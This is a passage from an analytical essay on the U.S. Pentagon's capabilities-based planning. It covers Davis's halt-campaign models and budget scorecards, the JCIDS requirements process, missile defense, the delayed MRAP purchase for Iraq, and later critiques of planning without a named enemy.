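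Planning only for the harshest case does not safely avoid the problem. A planner who looked only at the last row might decide that an early halt was impossible and drop the goal. *Effects-Based Operations* (2001), an earlier RAND monograph on how to model such campaigns, reported that analysts often settled for halting an army after 300 kilometers or more, although Kuwait City and Seoul both lie within 100 kilometers of a hostile border. The harshest case may also be mild in other respects. The Soviet bounding threat was, because, as Davis noted, an enemy gives warning when it gathers a large army.

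### How uncertain the inputs are

The numbers in the calculation are less certain than they look. The value of Z depends as much on the army's morale as on its size. Davis noted that 1,000 destroyed vehicles could be 20 percent of a poorly motivated force of five divisions, or half of a determined force of two. In many models, an army moves at 70 kilometers a day and stops after losing half its vehicles. According to *Effects-Based Operations*, analysts commonly used these figures, but not because anyone believed they were accurate.

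The killing power of a weapon varies even more. *Informing and Calibrating a Multiresolution Exploratory Analysis Model with High Resolution Simulation* (Davis, Bigelow and McEver, 2000) examines why RAND's own simulations gave very different results for the same type of long-range missile. The missile killed about three vehicles per shot in simulations for a 1996 study, but only a fifth to a tenth as many in simulations for a 1998 study. The first simulation had open terrain and tightly packed vehicles. In the second, the vehicles were spread out and often under trees, so a missile aimed at a clearing could arrive when few of them were in it. In the favorable case above, cutting the kills per shooter to a fifth would move the halt from 105 kilometers to about 310.

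Exploring many cases can also expose a tactic that works only in one. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, suggested concentrating all attacks on the front of the advancing columns. In an example in *Effects-Based Operations*, this halted a force of 7,000 vehicles on a single route after about 160 kilometers, compared with about 310 when the defenders attacked along the whole length of the columns. But the enemy could choose to advance along several routes, and with four, most of the advantage disappeared.

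In a 1999 report, Davis and colleagues tested 24 combinations of three factors against a small enemy and a large one. The factors were forces already in place (three levels), ability to fly early (two levels), and command and surveillance (four levels). The enemy advanced between 47 and 739 kilometers before being halted. Two of the 24 combinations stopped the small enemy within 100 kilometers, and five stopped the large enemy within a looser limit of 300. With the best command and surveillance, the small enemy never got farther than 116 kilometers, whatever the levels of the other two factors. Planners can use that result when deciding how to divide money between aircraft and headquarters.

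"Two of 24" is not a probability, because the fraction depends on which levels the analysts chose. Davis and colleagues also gave each uncertain quantity a range with probabilities and drew values at random. In one example the enemy was halted at about 360 kilometers on average, but the results varied enough that ground troops placed at that distance would face a considerable risk of being overrun. The input probabilities were guesses, so this technique shows what follows from the analysts' beliefs about the enemy but cannot correct them.

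Running the combinations requires simple models. A dozen quantities with three values each produce 531,441 cases, and a detailed simulation of a whole war may need new plans and data for every one. The National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) expressed doubt that analysts could cover the range of cases with large models. It recommended doing most of the exploration with simple models, and using detailed models and war games to study selected cases in depth. The missile puzzle shows why analysts need both, since a simple model would have accepted a value of three kills per shot without any warning.

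### Choosing within a budget

Once planners know roughly how much each proposal would improve each mission, they still have to choose among the proposals because they cannot afford them all. Davis illustrated this choice with a scorecard for six proposals, using invented figures. He scored each proposal from 0 to 10 under four headings, with the existing force at 5 on all of them. He gave a third of the weight to "Class-A" conflicts and a sixth to "Class-B" conflicts, two broad groups of wars. Force management, meaning the care of people and equipment, received a quarter, and the last quarter went to reassuring allies and deterring or discouraging rivals.

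The proposals included a package of small precision bombs, an extra squadron of F-22 fighters, a standing joint headquarters with staff from all the services ready before a crisis, and extra support for independent brigades. A brigade normally borrows its supply and support units from its parent division, so sending one abroad can leave the rest of the division almost unusable. More support units would let commanders use brigades separately. Davis stressed such "building blocks" because planners who do not know what the next war will be need pieces that commanders can combine in different ways.

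He divided each proposal's total score by its cost. The small bombs scored 6.2 and cost $50 million, which gave a ratio of 123. This overstates the value of cheap proposals. A $50 million proposal that achieved nothing would keep the baseline score of 5 and get a ratio of 100, compared with 27 for the headquarters. The scorecard was supposed to show where the next billion dollars would do the most good, so the gain over the baseline is the better measure. The table recomputes this gain from his scores, first with his weights and then with all the weight on one class of conflict.

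| Proposal | Cost ($ billion) | Gain per $ billion, Davis's weights | Class-A only | Class-B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bombs | 0.05 | 23 | 40 | 0 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 0.25 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Support for independent brigades | 0.30 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Extra F-22 squadron | 0.60 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Command and surveillance package 1 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Command and surveillance package 2 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

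With Davis's weights, the proposals rank in the same order as in his version, but the headquarters and the brigades are now almost tied, and the brigades return more than three times as much per dollar as the fighters. If planners consider only Class-A conflicts, the brigades drop to the same level as the fighters.

This would change what they buy. With $900 million and the original weights, the best purchase is the bombs, the headquarters and the brigades, which leaves $300 million unspent. If planners counted only Class-A conflicts, they would do better to replace the brigades with the F-22 squadron and spend the whole sum. Leaving out the wars and other purposes for which the brigades are useful is enough to remove them from the plan, even if nobody argues against them.

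Davis expected the bombs and the headquarters to rank high even if many of the assumptions changed. The recomputed figures support this for the headquarters, which returns between 7 and 8 points per billion in all three columns. The bombs' rank depends more on the weights, because in Davis's own scores they add nothing in Class-B conflicts. This matters only to someone who cares solely about those conflicts, but it shows why planners should try several sets of weights before calling a purchase robust.

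He suggested doing this with about three "views" that represent serious but different opinions. One might belong to an official who cares most about readiness for near-term wars. The other two might belong to officials who worry about later and larger wars. One of them wants to replace old equipment first, and the other would accept fewer but better units. If a proposal ranks high in all three views, its opponents would be embarrassed not to fund it. In Davis's experience this happened fairly often, particularly with dull items that no service had championed, such as spare parts for transport aircraft.

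### Limits of the method

The weights have no objective source. Davis wrote that planners have no rigorous way to trade one mission against another "without doing violence to the strategic issues". A scorecard can show that the brigades are the better option if Class-B conflicts matter enough, but the secretary has to decide whether they do. The choice of baseline is also a judgment, and it affects the comparison. If the force had no F-22s, the first squadrons might be worth far more than an extra squadron is now.

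Davis rejected basing the weights on the probabilities of different wars, since some wars are unlikely precisely because the United States is prepared for them. Cutting the forces that deter a war on the grounds that it is improbable may make it more probable. The argument is sound, but a service could use it to defend almost any force, since nobody can observe the wars that a force has prevented.

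Another weakness of the method is that it adds up the gains from separate purchases. In the Class-A example, the bombs, the headquarters and the fighters each raise the score by two points, so together they would raise it from 5 to 11 on a scale that ends at 10. Real purchases overlap or depend on each other, as aircraft depend on the bombs they carry. Davis acknowledged that the method relies on linear arithmetic, but said planners could often make the arithmetic fit by regrouping the proposals and rescaling the scores.

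Costs raise a similar difficulty, because many military assets serve several missions and no formula determines how much of the price belongs to each. The Predator drone could both watch a target and fire missiles at it. If planners charge its whole cost to surveillance, its strikes look almost free and few other weapons can compete. If they charge the cost to strikes, the surveillance looks free. An even split is just as arbitrary. The cost of people is even harder to divide, since a special forces soldier might fight, gather intelligence and help civilians on the same day. Capabilities-based planning makes the problem worse because it favors versatile assets and requires planners to compare more missions.

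The scorecard counts each proposal's full cost once and its benefits under every heading, so planners do not have to divide the cost among the headings. Instead, they must judge how much an improvement in surveillance is worth compared with an improvement in strikes, and weight the benefits accordingly. An official who manages the budget for a single mission cannot use this method, because the benefits to other missions do not appear in that official's accounts.

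Formal comparison can also hinder good decisions. Davis recalled that successive secretaries of defense funded the rapid deployment force for the Persian Gulf without a detailed comparison, because the need was plain and the cost modest. Opponents could have produced model runs in which NATO lost a war against the Soviet Union because two or three divisions had been moved from European duty, even though NATO had the equivalent of about 40. Davis, who had helped start the program and so was not a neutral judge of it, concluded that an informal search for cheap and valuable improvements is often adequate.

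The method also depends on analysts varying their assumptions. Davis (2016), in *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, found that Pentagon officials had intended their detailed standard scenarios as starting points for variations. Few variations followed, because each one required the offices involved to develop and coordinate a new concept of operations and new data. He proposed that planners choose, for each type of war, a "spanning set" of test cases that together strain every capability that matters. For the halt problem, the set might include a fast enemy, a sturdy one and one with durable air defenses. Services would have less room to tune a force to one convenient war, but they would have a strong interest in which cases went into the set.

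## What the Pentagon did with it, 2002 to 2008

Between 2002 and 2008, the Pentagon changed how it approved military requirements much more than it changed the analysis behind them. It set up a new approval system, a shared collection of scenarios, and boards to oversee groups of related capabilities, but these did not guarantee that planners would practice capabilities-based planning. The National Research Council's 2005 study of the Navy offered some simple tests of whether a service was following this approach. The service should aim for capabilities instead of particular ships and aircraft, consider what the other services could contribute, weigh more than one kind of risk, and say where the money will come from.

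### A new process for approving requirements

The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit, train and equip forces, but combatant commanders lead them in war. Each commander is in charge of a region, such as the Middle East, or a function, such as special operations. Before 2003, each service based its requirements on its own idea of how it would fight, and often tested them in scenarios that left out the other services. Officials tried to fit the results together only at the end of the budget cycle. In July 2002 Rumsfeld called this "a train wreck", according to Walker's *Capabilities-Based Planning* (2005), an Army War College paper on the new process.

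In March 2003, Rumsfeld asked Pete Aldridge, who had run the department's weapons buying, to lead a study of how the department decided what it needed. Aldridge's team found that the department put most of its effort into dividing up the money, and wanted it to focus on strategy and planning instead, with the secretary involved from the start. Under the team's proposal, combatant commanders would say what they lacked, the secretary would issue joint instructions, and officials would check the services' budgets against those instructions. Rumsfeld ordered much of this in October 2003, before the team had published its report. The commanders joined his senior planning council for the first time in January 2004.

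The Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS, had already started in June 2003. Under its rules, the sponsor of a proposal began by listing the tasks forces would have to perform, with the conditions and standard for each. The sponsor then compared the list with what current and planned forces could do. A task they could not perform to the standard was a "capability gap". The comparison was also supposed to reveal redundancies, where the forces had more than they needed and the department might save money. Finally, the sponsor looked for ways to fill the gap, including new training or organization as well as new equipment.

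For example, if a headquarters must be working within two days of an order and currently takes a week, the gap is five days. A permanent staff might close it without any new weapon. This is close to what Davis had recommended. But a sponsor can create a gap by setting a more demanding standard, even if the enemy and the forces have not changed.

The sponsor described the gap and ranked the possible solutions in an "initial capabilities document". One of several functional capabilities boards, each led by a general or an admiral, reviewed the document. The most important proposals then went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers from the services chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the council agreed that the gap needed filling, the sponsor could start looking for a system to fill it, and later returned with a second document specifying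 how that system had to perform.

The services therefore helped judge the proposals and also wrote most of them. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) counted 90 major initial proposals between July 2003 and May 2008. The services sponsored 60, the combatant commands 12, the Joint Staff eight, other defense agencies seven and the boards three.

Staffing explains much of this imbalance. Army and Air Force officials told GAO that each service had several hundred people working on capabilities, while most of the boards had 12 or fewer. The assessment behind a proposal could cost several million dollars and take several staff-years. Combatant commanders sent in a list of their most urgent shortages every year, but the items rarely became JCIDS proposals. Officials at the commands said they had to form a coalition with a service that wanted something similar.

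GAO also tracked 203 initial and later-stage proposals. The council had approved 140, 57 were still under review, and six were inactive because their sponsors had not resubmitted them. GAO found no proposal that had completed the process without approval. Reviewers did send weak proposals back for more work. But the process rarely forced a choice between competing needs, which left the department with more programs than it could afford.

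Approval took an average of 319 days for an initial document and 242 days for the later one. Sponsors could spend a year or more preparing a proposal first, so two years or more might pass between noticing a need and getting it approved. That may be reasonable for an aircraft that will fly for 40 years, but commanders at war needed something faster, and in 2005 the department opened a separate route for urgent needs.

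The reviews sometimes produced the cooperation Rumsfeld wanted. When the Navy asked for a precision landing system for its carriers, the board noticed that the Air Force had a similar need and that the same proposal could cover both. More often, reviewers had little influence. The Army hired the company that built the Air Force's Predator drone to develop a similar aircraft under a separate contract, and the two services then struggled to agree on common requirements.

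### Shared scenarios and a shared vocabulary

In the 1990s, a military service could win a budget argument by choosing a war scenario that favored it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff tried to prevent this with the Analytic Agenda, a program to produce standard scenarios and data for them. If the Air Force and the Navy assumed the same enemy army, bases and warning time, they could argue about what the results meant instead of whose assumptions to believe. The scenarios were also supposed to cover a much wider range of conflicts than wars with Iraq and North Korea.

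This was probably the part of the reform closest to Davis's method, which requires a wide set of scenarios to test forces against. But Davis found in 2016 that analysts rarely varied the standard scenarios, so these could easily turn back into point scenarios.

Pentagon officials also had trouble agreeing on what a capability was. They used the word for an aim (such as halting an invasion), for a task (such as suppressing air defenses), and for the squadron that would carry out the task. In 2004 the department tried to settle the matter by defining a capability as "the ability to achieve a desired effect under specified standards and conditions." The definition added that forces do this by combining "means and ways" to carry out tasks.

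More than 230 analysts and officials discussed the new planning that October. The Military Operations Research Society's record of the meeting, *Capabilities Based Planning* (2005), contains the definition and a glossary. The glossary defines a task as an activity that a commander assigns to somebody "to provide a capability", so task and capability are each defined in terms of the other. The definition of capability is clumsy but useful, because it requires a standard and conditions. The Army's old ten-day goal for Europe would meet that requirement, unlike the 2001 goal of "persistent surveillance".

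The budget was harder to express in these terms, so a secretary could not look up what the country was spending on, for example, halting invasions. In January 2004 a working group proposed sorting all military spending into categories under the four kinds of risk, with each dollar counted only once. Walker pointed out that the department did not yet have the definitions to do this. Equipment that serves several purposes, such as the Predator drone, does not fit into a single category, and the existing lists of military tasks ran to about 1,700 entries. When GAO complained that the department's multi-year spending plan had no link to capabilities, officials replied that they did not intend to add one and would develop separate tools instead.

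Officials hoped capability portfolios would help. A portfolio groups the programs that contribute to one purpose, such as surveillance, whichever service owns them, so that a manager can make trade-offs among them. Each of the JCIDS boards oversaw a portfolio, and the department's acquisition chief began planning reviews of whole capability areas. Neither could redirect much money. GAO explained in 2011 that the services considered the approved capabilities when drawing up their own spending plans, which left the services with most of the initiative in deciding what to fund.

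### What the analysts studied

The National Research Council's committee thought that the Navy's leaders had understood the new approach. It found their breakdown of the Navy's work into missions and tasks mostly sensible. For example, the breakdown had a separate entry for detecting moving targets on land, which the Navy had not traditionally emphasized and might otherwise have neglected. The engineers who developed ships and aircraft also impressed the committee.

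The staff work in between was much worse. In July 2004 Navy analysts briefed the committee on a study of a large conventional war. They had varied few of their assumptions and said they lacked the time to do more. They had also used their own scenarios instead of the department's standard ones. These scenarios put particular strain on naval forces, and the committee found it hard not to conclude that the analysts had chosen them to make "the Navy case" for money.

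The committee accepted that the Navy should study the wars that would strain it most, but objected to studying them alone. If the Air Force lost its bases near a war, for instance, the country would not have to rely solely on aircraft carriers, because long-range bombers could still reach the enemy. By the council's own tests, the Navy had begun to organize its work around capabilities, but its analysts still paid little attention to uncertainty or to the other services. The committee examined the Navy only three years after the 2001 review, so some of the faults might have been temporary, but it judged them more likely to be chronic. Its members had seen similar faults elsewhere in the department.

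The October 2004 workshop supports that judgment. Ryan Henry, a senior policy official, presented a chart that divided future challenges into four kinds:

- Traditional challenges come from conventional armed forces.
- Irregular challenges include terrorism and insurgency.
- Catastrophic challenges include terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction.
- Disruptive challenges come from new technologies that cancel out American advantages.

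The chart rated irregular challenges as very likely and traditional ones as increasingly unlikely. The insurgency in Iraq was then in its second year. But most of the studies participants presented were about traditional challenges, because analysts lacked accepted models for the other three types. One group of participants asked for a five-to-ten-page explanation of the principles of capabilities-based planning, since the department had still not issued complete guidance.

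Some of the delay came from how the department had justified the policy. Lamb (2005) argued in *Transforming Defense*, a National Defense University study, that the emphasis on uncertainty had set back work on scenarios. Some officials saw little reason to describe threats if threats no longer mattered. Others wanted to examine hundreds of cases and buy whatever helped in the most cases, even though losing some wars would be far worse than losing others. The department eventually settled on a varied set of cases ranked by importance.

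Lamb also noted that the Pentagon had a wide range of scenarios before 2000. It had rarely analyzed the unusual ones because it lacked suitable models, enough analysts and the political will to act on the results. A new doctrine could help with political will, but not directly with the lack of models and analysts. Planners who believed that tanks were the best weapon against other tanks could also still order a bigger tank by describing it as a capability to destroy tanks.

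Lamb did credit the shift with opening the debate to a wider range of wars and warning the services that their favorite programs were no longer safe. Rumsfeld canceled two large Army programs, the Crusader artillery vehicle and the Comanche helicopter. Lamb described the cancellations as accepting more risk in the near term to pay for more advanced forces later. They are the best evidence that the new thinking affected what the Pentagon bought. But Rumsfeld could have made the same decisions out of enthusiasm for transformation, and the cancellations do not show that anyone compared the options across many possible wars.

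### Missile defense

In January 2002, Rumsfeld created the Missile Defense Agency and exempted its very large program from the normal requirements process, under what was called a "capability-based" approach. A normal weapons program starts with fixed performance requirements, and testers later check the weapon against them. The new agency would instead field whatever defense the technology allowed and improve it in two-year blocks.

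Missile defense suits capability planning unusually well. The National Research Council mentioned it as a mission that analysts can study much as engineers would, by varying the main quantities rather than writing whole scenarios. An interceptor's designers need to know the speed, path and number of the incoming warheads and whether decoys accompany them, but not why somebody launched the missile. Nobody could predict how good North Korean or Iranian missiles would become, so any fixed requirement would have been partly a guess.

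In December 2002 President Bush ordered the agency to have the first defenses in place in 2004. Crews lowered the first interceptor for long-range missiles into a silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, in July 2004. In the next two attempted intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to leave its silo. A test in September 2006 succeeded. By the end of 2007, the agency had 24 of these interceptors in Alaska and California, along with new radars and ship-based interceptors for shorter-range missiles. It had spent roughly $7 billion to $9 billion a year.

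GAO audited the program every year. In March 2008 it reported that the agency had fielded fewer items and conducted fewer tests than planned for the latest two-year block, while costs had risen by about $1 billion. The agency had also postponed some of the work to later blocks, which made it hard to tell what the block had cost. GAO could not determine whether the whole system met its performance goal, because the agency had flown too few tests to confirm its computer models. The auditors thought the agency's unusual freedom had helped it field the system faster but had also made it less accountable.

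The exemption helped the agency put interceptors in silos within two years of the president's order, but it also removed the standard for judging whether the defense was good enough. Capabilities-based planning does not require giving up such a standard. The Strat-X analysts of the 1960s avoided choosing a single war and still measured success by the number of warheads that would arrive.

The program also depended more on named enemies than its label suggests. Two dozen interceptors might stop a few missiles from North Korea but could do little against a large Russian attack, so the planners had in effect chosen which kind of enemy to defend against. Bush and Rumsfeld would probably have built something similar even if the Pentagon had never adopted capabilities-based planning. Bush had campaigned on missile defense, and Rumsfeld had led the commission that warned about missiles in 1998.

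### Roadside bombs in Iraq

In Iraq the Pentagon knew who the enemy was and what weapon it was using, and suitable vehicles already existed. *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009) examines why most American troops did not get those vehicles until late in the war.

By June 2003, three months after the invasion, improvised explosive devices had become the insurgents' preferred weapon. General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, soon called them his main threat. By December they were causing about half of American combat deaths. The standard light vehicle, the Humvee, had little or no armor. When the Army armored the sides, insurgents buried larger bombs in the road to attack the underside, which was still weak.

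A mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, sits higher off the ground and carries heavier armor. According to Small Wars Journal, South African designers had developed MRAPs decades earlier, when their army was fighting an enemy that mined the roads. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the department had known about the danger from mines and improvised bombs before 2003 but had set no requirement for MRAPs. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published parts of the findings.

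The American military had also faced the problem before. It developed the up-armored Humvee after its intervention in Somalia, let the program lapse, and hurriedly revived it for Bosnia. When the Iraq war began, only 2 percent of the Army's 110,000 Humvees had armor.

Capabilities-based planning should have caught this kind of problem. The 2001 review told planners to ask how an enemy might fight. Without predicting a war in Iraq, they could have seen that a weak enemy facing American troops on the roads was likely to use mines. But none of the review's six goals for transformation dealt with protecting troops during a long occupation, and planners had not expected to carry one out.

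#### The request and the regular process

Military police in Iraq urgently requested better armored vehicles in June 2003, and other commanders began asking for MRAPs that September. On February 17, 2005, Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, a Marine commander, sent a formal urgent request, arguing that the Marines should not keep taking casualties that vehicles already on the market could prevent.

Senior Marine officers discussed the matter at the end of March. The assistant commandant ordered a study of whether to develop or buy a mine-resistant vehicle and asked for the results at the next meeting. The officers never received them. The Marines decided to wait for a future vehicle that would combine good protection with better mobility than an MRAP.

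In June the commandant, General Michael Hagee, decided to replace the Humvees in Iraq with up-armored ones. Officials at the command handling the request stopped processing it in August because they saw the new Humvees as the answer to the bomb threat, according to the inspector general's findings, reported in Stars and Stripes' *Probe* (2008). The inspector general objected that up-armored Humvees did not adequately protect Marines from bombs under the vehicle, which were becoming more common.

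The officers later disagreed about what they had meant. CBS News reported that Hagee told investigators he had not intended to rule out MRAPs. Hejlik said in 2007 that he had wanted the vehicles within two to five years and that buying armored Humvees had been the right decision. The inspector general rejected this account because Hejlik had called the need urgent in his request and given it the highest priority.

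The request had gone through the Marines' own channel for urgent needs, so JCIDS was not responsible for this part of the delay. The joint council received a request for 185 MRAPs in May 2006 and another for 1,000 in July, and approved both that year. Even then, the services did not put the vehicles in their regular budgets. In March 2007 an Army general told Congress that his service had a valid requirement for only 335.

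#### The special arrangements

The Pentagon had meanwhile built several organizations outside the regular process. One, the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, was supposed to speed up the purchase of lifesaving equipment. Another, the Joint IED Defeat Organization, grew out of a small unit the Army set up in 2003 to defeat roadside bombs. It received $12.4 billion from 2006 to 2008 and concentrated on finding the bombs and the people who made them. It had no authority to buy vehicles.

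Its efforts had some effect. The share of bombs that caused casualties fell from more than 50 percent early in the war to less than 10 percent by the autumn of 2007. But the insurgents planted so many more bombs that American deaths kept rising for much of that time.

Robert Gates, who had replaced Rumsfeld as Secretary of Defense, made MRAPs the department's top purchasing priority in May 2007. The joint council then approved 7,774 vehicles and soon afterwards 15,374. The department ordered vehicles while it was still testing them, and manufacturers bought steel with their own money before they had firm orders. By July 2009, according to GAO, manufacturers had produced 16,204 vehicles and the department had fielded 13,848. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) reports that Congress had provided $22.7 billion, or about $1.4 million per vehicle.

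Once someone with authority decided to buy MRAPs, the department and its suppliers delivered more than 10,000 in about a year and a half. Lamb and colleagues therefore blamed the delay on the requirements process, not on the officials who bought the equipment. The comparison is persuasive, although the buyers also had an emergency budget and an existing design, which most weapons programs lack.

#### How many lives the vehicles saved

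Estimates of how much protection MRAPs offered varied widely. General Robert Magnus, the assistant commandant of the Marines, told Congress in March 2007 that they were up to 400 percent more effective than up-armored Humvees and might cut casualties by as much as two-thirds. *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Feickert, 2008), a January 2008 briefing for Congress, mentioned descriptions of them as twice as protective. In the June update, Feickert replaced this with "significantly more protection" and gave no figure.

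Lamb and colleagues supported Magnus's estimate with figures from Iraq. Bombs accounted for almost 60 percent of American casualties there when MRAPs began to arrive in large numbers in November 2007, and 5 percent in December 2008, when 10,000 MRAPs were deployed.

That drop does not isolate the effect of the vehicles. During the same period, the United States sent additional brigades to Iraq and moved its troops closer to the population, and Sunni tribal leaders began to cooperate with them. The insurgents made fewer attacks of all kinds. Lamb and colleagues acknowledged this but still treated the decline as support for the two-thirds estimate. A better test would compare deaths from similar bombs in MRAPs and in up-armored Humvees.

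They also estimated how many more people would have survived if the vehicles had been supplied in response to the February 2005 request. With a 65 percent "save rate", they calculated that 2,612 Americans would have died in Iraq through 2008 instead of 4,221, a difference of 1,609. That difference looks too high. Saving 1,609 people at that rate would require about 2,475 deaths that an MRAP might have prevented, which is 59 percent of all American deaths since the invasion, including those in the two years before the request. Some bomb victims were also on foot, or in tanks and other vehicles that MRAPs would not have replaced.

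Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marines, made a less specific charge in January 2008, accusing the Marine Corps of "gross mismanagement". Fox News' *Pentagon Inspector General to Probe Delay in Mine-Resistant Vehicle Deliveries* described the allegation that the delay had led to hundreds of casualties. This is plausible if the vehicles were even moderately better than armored Humvees, but the published figures are not enough for a reliable count.

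#### Whether the Pentagon should have bought them

Some critics thought the purchase was a mistake. Barry McCaffrey, a retired Army general, called the MRAP "the wrong vehicle, too late". The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, was skeptical of the rushed production. Its report *Of IEDs and MRAPs* asked how much the Pentagon could spend on protection against one weapon without making the force less useful for other missions. MRAPs were too heavy and unstable for many narrow streets and rough tracks. Army and Marine officials also argued that insurgents would build bigger bombs.

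Lamb and colleagues replied that the same argument would rule out all armor. Bigger bombs take more time and material to make and bury, which gives troops a better chance of catching the people who plant them. This seems right, though it does not settle how many MRAPs to buy. Lamb and colleagues themselves thought the Pentagon could not have been expected to own a large fleet before the war, but should have had more armored Humvees and other light armored vehicles, as several allies did.

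Capabilities-based planners could have reached a similar answer by keeping a small number of MRAPs, a tested design and a plan for expanding production. The Army had bought a few for clearing mines, which helped manufacturers move quickly in 2007. Such a hedge costs far less than a full fleet, but it works only if someone decides in time that the danger has arrived.

The doctrine's preference for versatile equipment may have made that decision harder. The Marines who waited for a vehicle that could do everything were reasoning in a way that capabilities-based planning encourages. But the services had neglected equipment for irregular wars long before 2001, and they had other reasons to hesitate, including the price and a hope that the occupation would be short. Pressure from casualties, Congress and Gates finally produced the vehicles.

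Several months after Gates made MRAPs the top priority, Pentagon officials told Congress that they expected to store the vehicles after the war. The service chiefs thought such large, heavy vehicles might not suit the mobile operations they were planning for. Their concern about mobility was reasonable, and by 2009 the department was developing a smaller MRAP for Afghanistan's mountains and poor roads.

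## Did it lose sight of the enemy and raise spending?

Supporters of the ground forces had complained for years that Rumsfeld shortchanged soldiers in two wars to pay for advanced weapons, above all the F-22 fighter, that might matter in some later one. The late purchase of armored vehicles for Iraq fit that complaint. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, who likened officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to people who buy flood insurance when their hilltop house is on fire. Other critics objected to planning without a named enemy, regardless of what the Pentagon bought.

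### Planning without an enemy

Colonel Michael Pietrucha made the fullest case that planners lost sight of the enemy, in the 2015 USNI News essay where he called capabilities-based planning intellectually lazy. His model of good planning was AirLand Battle, a doctrine the Army published in 1981 for fighting the Soviet Union and its allies in central Europe. The Army knew the ground, the likely routes of attack, and the enemy's equipment and supply system, and it kept that knowledge up to date. After 2001, in his view, planners faced a "fog bank". Their imagined enemy had advanced weapons but no geography, allies, aims, weaknesses or preferred way of fighting, so they could only compare its weapons with their own.

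His example is a short-range stealth fighter. It would have been an excellent weapon in Europe in 1990, because NATO had plenty of airfields and most were hardened against attack. The Pacific is much larger and its islands are scattered. Pietrucha thought that in a war with China only Okinawa would be a workable base for such fighters, and Chinese missiles could destroy it. Range and payload matter far more than stealth in the Pacific, so a bomber would be more useful. A planner who asks only whether stealth is a good capability will miss these differences between regions.

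The example is a strong argument for studying geography, but weaker evidence that capabilities-based planning led the Pentagon to buy the wrong aircraft. Dov Zakheim, who had been the Pentagon's chief financial officer under Rumsfeld, wrote in *The Quadrennial Defense Review* (2005) that the country faced radically different threats from those that had given rise to the two big fighter programs of the time, the F-22 and the Joint Strike Fighter. The F-22 goes back to the 1980s, when planners had a named enemy in Europe, and a fighter that needs many nearby airfields is the sort of weapon that planning for one specified war tends to produce. Davis's method should have exposed the problem, because it requires analysts to vary the bases that defenders can use. Rumsfeld's planners still deserve some of the blame, since they kept both programs going.

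Both sides also cite the 1991 Gulf War in their favor. Pietrucha credited AirLand Battle with producing the army that won it. Air & Space Forces Magazine credited the broad capabilities, such as the F-117 stealth aircraft, that Harold Brown, defense secretary in the late 1970s, had funded without Iraq in mind. They were describing much the same force. It had prepared to fight the Soviet Union, and it beat a different enemy in a desert, as the theory of the bounding threat would predict. It helped that Iraq fought with a large tank army and mostly Soviet equipment.

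Pietrucha also argued that advanced weapons deter an enemy only if it sees a plan and the will to use them. He listed opponents whom American technology had failed to deter since 2001, including al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Russia in Ukraine and China in the South China Sea. But he also cited Vietnam, where the enemy fought on against better-equipped Americans even though the Pentagon was then planning against a named opponent. Lists of surprises have a similar weakness. Air & Space Forces Magazine blamed planning around point scenarios for five surprises, including the Iraqi insurgency and the Taliban's revival, but both of these came after Rumsfeld had changed the policy.

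Davis had answered the main charge in advance. He warned planners against relying on one or two point scenarios, not against studying enemies. He even conceded part of what Pietrucha would later say, writing that serious planning needs the concreteness of particular scenarios and that people think more creatively about a problem when the scenario is real or clearly stands in for something real.

*Bad Idea*, a 2017 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the whole dispute "largely false". By then nobody wanted to plan around only two wars. Neither of the two standard scenarios of the 1990s had happened, either: the United States had invaded Iraq, instead of Iraq invading its neighbors again, and North Korea had not invaded the South. CSIS thought the useful question was how to divide money between gaps that planners could already see and needs that a wider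 set of scenarios might reveal.

Pietrucha's proposal supports this reading. He wanted planners to study China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as individual opponents, and he admitted that these four did not cover every danger. A planner who studied them this way and tested several versions of each war would be close to following Davis. Pietrucha and Davis would still disagree about how much to spend on preparing for other enemies.

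These replies are a much better defense of the method than of the Pentagon's use of it. Davis wrote in 2002, before the Pentagon had used the method much. CSIS blamed the confusion on an "extraordinarily poor description" in the 2001 review and thought it was too late to rescue the term. Some officials took the review to mean that they didn't need to describe threats, which is the mistake Pietrucha attacked. Required analysis was also missing. In 2008, GAO reviewed 19 proposals for new surveillance and intelligence systems and found that the sponsors of 12 had not completed the required assessment of existing and planned systems. Whether or not they name an enemy, sponsors need that assessment to know whether there is a gap to fill.

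### Too much uncertainty

Planners who consider many enemies still have to decide which ones to spend the most on countering. In a 2006 article in the journal *Survival*, the defense analyst Michael Fitzsimmons argued that stressing uncertainty too much can weaken analysis. If officials trust no forecast, analysts have little reason to separate likely dangers from unlikely ones, and leaders fall back on what they already believed.

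Davis's scorecard shows how this could happen, because the best purchase depends on the weights that officials give to different kinds of war. An official who calls the future unknowable must still choose weights. If those weights aren't based on estimates of how likely each kind of war is, colleagues can dispute only the official's taste.

Davis left himself open to this criticism when he refused to base the weights on probabilities, which depend partly on how well American forces deter a war. Analysts could account for deterrence by estimating how likely a war would be with and without the forces in question. These estimates would be rough, but officials could debate them.

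The usual reply is that forecasts of war are too inaccurate to base plans on. Lawrence Freedman and Colin Gray, two of the best-known scholars of strategy, both concluded roughly this in their books, as Fitzsimmons reported in *Strategic Insights* (2018). In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, argued that the demand for predictions will always exceed the ability to make them, and that the Pentagon is especially attached to them. He considered planning across a range of scenarios good practice but no guarantee against failure.

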